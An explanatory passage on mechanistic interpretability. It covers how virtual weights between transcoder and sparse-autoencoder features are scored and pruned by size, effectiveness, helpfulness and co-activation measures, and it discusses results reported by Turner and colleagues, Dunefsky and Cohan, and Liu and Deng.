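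Effectiveness doesn't distinguish a change for the better from a change for the worse. Helpfulness does, because it is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight to output token $j$, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log\!\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + sw\,\mathbb{1}_{j=t}\right],$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. If $w$ is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for the other tokens. The second term applies only when $j$ is the right answer. With $sw = 1$ and $p_j = 0.3$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 when some other token follows and raises it by 0.79 when $j$ follows. The weight is therefore helpful if $j$ follows more than 21% of the time.

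Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure than effectiveness. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so a reliable average can require a billion tokens. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every virtual weight, but estimated helpfulness only for samples and worked examples.

### Completing "ACETYLCHOLINE"

The training text includes academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last input token is "IN". The direct path from input to output gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION". "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

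The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the second term in the helpfulness formula never applies, and the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths push "utions" down. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters. The weights differ much less in size than in effectiveness. The median weight is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

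This example doesn't depend on how well the transcoder separates features, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. The interference comes from fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions.

### Features whose largest weights are useful or misleading

Size worked well for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are helpful ones that point to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress pieces of Latin-script words such as " European". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changed the list.

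Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights, which point to tokens in Arabic script, are either ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the ranking, but some clearly harmful weights remained among the helpful ones near the top.

A third feature, which is active at line breaks in lists of code declarations, shows how large weights can cancel. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. The large weights therefore don't show that the feature tracks position. The weight from the line-break token itself is small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens.

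Turner and colleagues found that attention signals that the text is this kind of code, at line breaks and at other whitespace. The negative weights then keep the feature inactive at the other whitespace. The line-break weight and the negative weights all ranked high by effectiveness and helpfulness, while a list of the largest positive weights would have pointed to position.

### Removing the least effective weights

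To see whether these cases are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Weights with low effectiveness barely affected the loss, and those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families the top one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. There was a similar gap in size in some families but not in others.

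The researchers then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms. The intact model has a loss of 3.38, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among all tokens.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Even the last figure is only 1.4% of the model's advantage over uniform guessing. Removing the smallest weights first did far more harm at every level of pruning. It also did more harm in each family separately, except for the negative weights from features to output tokens.

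A change of basis therefore doesn't make size a reliable measure of importance. Size still doesn't reflect whether two units are ever active together, or whether the target matters when they are. Effectiveness includes this information, but that information has to be collected from text.

### How many weights are left

Removing interference still leaves too many weights for people to read, contrary to the hope behind this work. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Among the weights that had any effect, about 55% were helpful, which is not far from the 50% that random signs would give. Counting only weights whose benefit is statistically clear still leaves tens of per cent of them, or tens of millions of weights in a one-layer model.

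The count is less discouraging if weights with tiny benefits don't matter. In the sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights (about 8 million) would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% (about 45 million) would preserve 99%.

The estimate assumes that the effects of separate removals add up, which often fails for heads and may fail here too. It would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight. Pruning by effectiveness until only 1% of the weights remained, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, made predictions much worse.

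They conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units, not the choice of score. For example, if any of 500 tokens that end words can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin them, representing this rule with a separate unit for each token takes 500,000 weights. With one unit for word endings and another for word beginnings, it takes 1,501 weights, of which 1,500 assign tokens to the two units and one connects the units. The researchers suspect that a basis like this would make the model much sparser, but they haven't found one. Some of their transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the four heads probably are too.

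It's also uncertain how far the figures apply to other models. Turner and colleagues trained their model without weight decay and stopped while its loss was still falling. Either could affect the number of useless weights. Large models also have normalisation and many layers, so their virtual weights describe the computation less exactly.

### Cheaper scores from co-activation

Measuring effectiveness in full isn't practical for a large model, because a dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs. An earlier method uses statistics on which features are active together. According to Turner and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing* found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together.

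Expected residual attribution (ERA) scores a virtual weight by its average contribution to the target feature over a body of text. Suppose a weight of 10 connects two features that are active together on one token in a million, and a weight of 0.5 connects two that are active together on 1% of tokens. If the source features have strength 1 when active, the average contributions are 0.00001 and 0.005, so the smaller weight scores 500 times as high. The target-weighted version, TWERA, counts contributions more when the target feature is strongly active.

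Both scores are based on the assumption that a large effect on a feature inside the model will also have a large effect on the output. But a later layer may cancel the effect, or the feature may promote only tokens that are implausible in that context. Turner and colleagues still found that a version of ERA gave results close to effectiveness in their model. They think finding a better basis would help more than refining these scores further.

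In their toy models, Olah and colleagues compared several such shortcuts with each weight's actual effect on the loss. The shortcuts looked more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit the selected weights preserved than by how many of the useful weights they found. Explaining one prompt at a time also limits interference, because only features active on that prompt can appear in the explanation. This was the main reason the group had worked with graphs for single prompts.

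### Norms for one chosen output

Size does better when a researcher first specifies which prediction matters. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) do this with a method called observable propagation. An observable is a weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". If the vector $n$ holds these weights (1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for every other token) and $U$ is the unembedding matrix, a head's feature vector for the observable is

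$$y = W_V W_O U n.$$

If we ignore the final normalisation, a head that attends fully to a position with normalised vector $x$ changes the difference between the two logits by $x \cdot y$. The norm of $y$ therefore measures the strength of the OV circuit only in the direction that separates "she" from "he".

Dunefsky and Cohan computed this norm for every head in GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They compared the norms with results from path patching, which replaces a head's contribution on one prompt with its contribution on a matching prompt. Here, the matching prompt had a name of the other gender. The table shows the four heads with the largest norms.

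| Head | Norm of feature vector | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| layer 18, head 11 | 237.3 | below 0.6 |
| layer 17, head 14 | 236.2 | 5.0 |
| layer 13, head 11 | 186.4 | 3.1 |
| layer 15, head 13 | 145.4 | 1.2 |

Three of these four heads also had the three largest effects, in the same order. With 384 heads, such agreement is very unlikely to be chance. The exception is the head with the largest norm. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that its QK circuit may be responsible. The norm doesn't measure whether the head attends to the name.

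The same four heads had the largest norms for "her" against "him", and the same three had the largest effects. This is hardly an independent test, because each of the four heads had similar feature vectors for the two tasks, with cosine similarities between 0.94 and 0.99. The method also covers only a head's direct effect on the output, unless the researcher specifies a longer path through later components. Ranking by $\|y\|$, like ranking by the Frobenius norm, assumes that the inputs don't favour any particular direction.

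Normalisation can also distort the ranking. Suppose two heads have equally long feature vectors, but the residual stream has length 5 where the first head reads it and length 50 where the second does. Both heads receive normalised inputs of the same length, so they can contribute equally to the answer. If the feature vectors were calculated for the stream before normalisation, the second head's would be a tenth as long as the first's, because normalisation divides by the length of the stream. Dunefsky and Cohan therefore correct for that length when they compare paths that begin with a normalisation step. For single heads, they can ignore normalisation, because the final normalisation rescales the contributions of all heads equally.

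### What features of equal size do

Virtual weights can also show what a single SAE feature does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) studied residual stream features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B without collecting texts that activate them. They multiplied the vector that a feature writes by the unembedding matrix to see which output tokens it promotes, and the vector that activates the feature by the embedding matrix to see which input tokens it responds to.

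A feature counted as semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the Gemma models promoted a coherent group of tokens, with higher shares in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama, features in the early layers mostly detected input tokens, while features in later layers promoted output tokens. The share of semantic features depends heavily on the thresholds. In Gemma-2-9B, it ranged from 10% with stricter thresholds to 50% with looser ones, but the pattern across layers stayed similar.

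A feature without a coherent group of tokens may still direct attention. For each head in the next layer, Liu and Deng calculated the attention score between every pair of features and applied a softmax over the whole dictionary. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features had more than 95% of their attention on ten others in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama. Real text never activates the whole dictionary at once, so some of these strong connections may be interference weights between features that never occur together.

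To check the roles they had found, the researchers removed features from the running model. They matched each feature with a control feature that lacked the role but was active at the same position and wrote a vector of nearly the same norm per unit of activation. Removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing its control changed the same logit by a median of about 0.1 or less.

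This comparison favours the semantic feature, because it measures the token that this feature promotes most. But removing the semantic feature also changed the probabilities of all tokens far more. In a similar test of features that had seemed to direct attention, removing one typically changed the head's attention pattern about a hundred times as much as removing its counterpart.

These results suggest that vectors with equal norms can have very different effects depending on their direction. But Liu and Deng report matching only the norms, and the size of what a feature adds to the stream is its vector's norm multiplied by its activation. They tested each chosen feature on the text that activated it most strongly, while the feature it was compared with only had to be active on that text. Some of the difference in effect may therefore come from the size of what they removed.
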